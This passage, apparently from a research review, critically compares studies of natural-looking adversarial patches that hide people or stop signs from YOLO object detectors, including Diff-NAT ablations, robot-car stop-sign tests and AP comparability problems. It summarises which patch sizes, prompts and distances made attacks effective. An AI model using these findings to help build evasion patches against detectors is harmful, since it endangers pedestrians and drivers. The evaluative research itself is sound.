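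*Diff-NAT* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) lets the optimizer change the subject of the picture. The prompt starts as "A high quality image of a dog". The image generator, Stable Diffusion, represents each word as a vector, and the optimizer may adjust the vector for "dog", so the picture can drift towards a bird or something else that fools the detector better. The optimizer also searches over the starting noise, which changes the picture's details. It alternates 15 rounds on the word with 200 on the noise, for 630 rounds in total.

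A limit of 0.2 is meant to keep the noise close to the kind the generator was trained on. As printed, the formula would clip every number in the noise to between −0.2 and 0.2, changing about 84% of the numbers in ordinary random noise. The limit presumably applies to the change from the starting noise.

Nothing in the loss keeps the adjusted word near a real one, so Diff-NAT enlarges the set of permitted pictures as well as improving the search. Under the formal argument, a larger set can contain a stronger patch. Whether naturalness now reduces attack success by less depends on whether people find the new pictures as natural as the old ones.

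Yan and colleagues tested the parts of the method on YOLOv3:

| What the optimizer could change | Prompt | Image width | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and noise | Dog, at the start | 256 pixels | 22.87% |
| Subject only | Dog, at the start | 256 | 32.97% |
| Noise only | Dog | 256 | 56.53% |
| Noise only | Dog | 512 | 24.24% |
| Noise only | Astronaut riding a horse | 512 | 25.35% |
| Noise only | Cat on a windowsill | 512 | 53.88% |
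| Noise only | Sunflower field | 512 | 60.11% |

At 256 pixels, fixing the prompt raised AP from 22.87% to 56.53%, which suggests that the choice of subject matters a lot. The results at 512 pixels support this, with AP ranging from 24.24% to 60.11% across the four fixed prompts. That range is much larger than the 4 points by which a similarity loss weakened Guesmi and colleagues' attack. The astronaut result also counts against the guess that a human figure weakens a patch by giving the detector evidence of a person.

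The dog at 512 pixels complicates this result, because it came within 1.4 points of the full method even with its prompt fixed. Yan and colleagues attribute the gain from the larger size to the generator working better at 512 pixels. The larger image also gives the optimizer four times as many numbers to adjust, 16,384 instead of 4,096. Much of the apparent benefit of changing the subject may therefore come from compensating for an unsuitable image size. They don't report the full method at 512 pixels. The ablation does show that poor search settings and an unlucky subject can each reduce a natural-looking patch's attack performance by more than 30 points, separate from any effect of naturalness itself.

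### How close Diff-NAT comes to an undisguised patch

Diff-NAT reduced AP on YOLOv2 to 4.37%, compared with 9.70% for the prompt-guided patch, the best earlier natural-looking one. In its paper's comparison, it produced the lowest AP on all six detectors that it attacked directly, but its lead on YOLOv4-tiny is doubtful. For that detector, Yan and colleagues list 9.64% for Diff-NAT, 23.70% for Hu's patch and 23.15% for Lin's. The original papers reported 8.67% for Hu's patch and 8.45% for Lin's, both lower than Diff-NAT's result.

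Transfer was less consistent. In 11 of 30 tests on detectors not used in the optimization, an earlier natural-looking method did better than Diff-NAT. For example, Diff-NAT's patch optimized on YOLOv3-tiny left YOLOv3 at 50.95%, while Hu's left it at 28.81%. On three other sets of photographs, Diff-NAT beat three earlier methods every time, by 0.4 to 9 points.

Yan and colleagues did not include an undisguised patch in these tests. Most of their figures for Hu's method are the ones Hu and colleagues published, so they evidently treat the two set-ups as equivalent. On that assumption, it is possible to compare three patches made on YOLOv2:

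| Patch made on YOLOv2 | AP on YOLOv2 | Average AP on five other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues, undisguised | 2.1% | 17.4% |
| Yan and colleagues | 4.4% | 33.9% |
| Hu and colleagues, dog | 12.1% | 40.7% |

Diff-NAT reduced the gap to the undisguised patch from 10 points to 2 on YOLOv2, but only from 23 points to 17 on the other detectors. Weaker search in earlier methods therefore seems to explain most of the white-box gap but less of the transfer gap. Both gaps would be larger if the comparison used a stronger undisguised patch than the one from 2019.

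In a vote, 45 people each picked the four most natural patches out of 16. Diff-NAT's patch for YOLOv3 got the most votes, with 34 people (76%) picking it. All six of Diff-NAT's patches finished in the top nine, but the other five got only 12 to 17 votes each, and random picking would give about 11. The vote included no ordinary pictures, so it ranks the patches against one another without showing how natural any of them looks.

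For the physical test, Yan and colleagues attached prints 40 cm wide to volunteers. In their photographs, four detectors miss the wearer of their patch but mostly find people wearing earlier patches. They give no numbers for how often either happened, so the 4.37% isn't evidence about printed patches.

### A stop sign in front of a small robot car

Tests of printed, natural-looking patches often lack a simple control, a plain square of the same size. D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) included one in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*. They used Hu's method to make patches of a peacock, a dog and a bear, and stuck them on a stop sign in front of a small research car. The car ran a compact version of YOLOv5, and they optimized the patches on a larger version. They trained both versions on sign images pasted onto backgrounds from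 the car's camera, to keep mismatched training data from distorting the result.

The tests covered three patch sizes at five distances from 0.30 to 0.90 metres. Each combination's score is the detector's confidence in the stop sign, averaged over 15 seconds and three positions on the sign. The table shows how much the confidence changed.

| Patch size and distance | White square | Black square | Three natural-looking patches |
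|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 0.30 m | +0.02 | 0.00 | −0.13 to −0.22 |
| Large, 0.30 m | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.36 |
| Large, 0.60 m | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.04 to −0.11 |
| Large, 0.90 m | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.00 to −0.01 |

The small patches at 0.30 metres are the clearest evidence that the patterns themselves had an effect, since plain squares of that size had none. The large patches lowered confidence more, but so did the large plain squares, and most of the drop came from covering the sign. At 0.60 metres, the black square worked better than any of the patterns. At 0.90 metres, the patterns had almost no effect.

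At the closest distance, a large patch filled about 14% of the camera's image, which favored the attack. The best result lowered average confidence from 0.78 to 0.42. Whether the car would miss the sign depends on its confidence threshold, and D'Urso and colleagues did not test braking. They also did not compare the results with an undisguised adversarial patch, so the attack may have been weak partly because it was transferred from one version of YOLOv5 to another.

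### Measuring a cost across a whole scene

A result from one distance or angle can mislead even with a good control. AdvScene, Yuan and Zhang's system for inserting fixed patches into 3D models of real scenes, provides an example. They compared its renderings with photographs, taken from matching camera positions, of printed patches on seven objects. They also tried the usual shortcut of warping a flat image of the patch and pasting it into the picture.

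The patches succeeded in 45.3% of the photographs, 46.0% of AdvScene's renderings and 51.7% of the pasted images. The average for pasted images was within about 6 points of the average for photographs because large errors cancelled out. From less than 1 metre away and at an angle of more than 45 degrees, the real patches succeeded in 0.2% of photographs, while the pasted patches succeeded in 60% of images. AdvScene's reported 99.3% agreement is also an average, so it doesn't show the errors at long range.

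Yuan and Zhang varied some milder constraints, though they did not test natural-looking patches. A penalty on the size of changes to pixel values, which makes a patch less garish, hardly affected the range of distances and angles over which it worked. A penalty on unprintable colours also had little effect on that range. These results suggest that a designer can sometimes tone down a patch with little loss of effectiveness, but they may not apply to patches that hide people, because the patches tested had to make a classifier output a chosen label.

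They also propose a useful measure for hard viewing conditions, attack gain, which is the detector's failure rate with the patch minus its failure rate without it. If a detector misses a person in 70% of distant photographs with a patch and 50% without, the gain is 20 points. The raw success rate of 70% would include failures caused by distance alone.

### Why AP values from different papers cannot be ranked

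Three groups tested Hu's method on the same collection of pedestrian photographs, the INRIA Person dataset. In each case they made the patch on the detector under test:

| Measured by | YOLOv2, grey square | YOLOv2, natural-looking patch | YOLOv4, grey square | YOLOv4, natural-looking patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 72.7% | 12.1% | 66.5% | 22.6% |
| Li and colleagues | 57.8% | 17.7% | 79.9% | 64.2% |
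| Zhou and colleagues | 67.8% | 38.0% | 75.2% | 72.6% |

The method works well on YOLOv4 according to the first row but barely works according to the last. Some of this difference comes from the optimization, since a group may put less effort into tuning a rival's method than its own. But a grey square involves no optimization, and its scores on YOLOv2 still differ by 15 points. That difference must come from how the groups set up and score the test.

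Patch size is one likely cause. In Hu and colleagues' tests on YOLOv4-tiny, AP was 74.6% at a patch scale factor of 0.1, 17.3% at 0.2 and 5.9% at 0.25. Yan and colleagues mention a scale ratio but don't give its value. The ground-truth labels also differ. Hu and colleagues use the detector's own output as labels, so AP without a patch is always 100%. Li and colleagues report 91.5% for YOLOv5 without a patch, so they must be using other labels, probably the dataset's human annotations.

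Diff-NAT's main comparison uses results from two groups' tests. The 9.70% for the prompt-guided patch comes from Li's paper, and the 4.37% comes from Yan's own test. The two groups' grey-square results could differ by more than the 5-point lead, so the lead doesn't establish which patch is stronger.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would use one detector with fixed weights and a fixed threshold. Researchers would make a disguised and an undisguised patch with the same program, photographs and number of optimization steps, changing only the constraint. They would print both at the same size on the same printer and material, attach them in the same place on the same people, and photograph them with the same camera at the same distances and angles. The controls would be a plain grey square and the disguised patch's starting image, before optimization. To measure transfer,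 researchers would run the photographs of the printed patches through other detectors.

Comparing stealthy and unconstrained patches requires several of each, because success rate varies with the starting point of the optimization. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With one patch of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, which could hide most of the drops in success rate reported in this section. With five of each, it falls to about 3. Filming a single patch for thousands of frames doesn't reduce this error, because every frame shows the result of the same optimization run.

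The same experiment should include human ratings. Raters should see people wearing the printed patches mixed in with people wearing ordinary printed shirts, at the same distances used to test the detector. Repeating the test at several strengths of the constraint would then give a curve of attack success against naturalness. If a disguise lowers attack success by 10 points and raters can still pick out the wearer, the designer has weakened the attack without hiding it from people.
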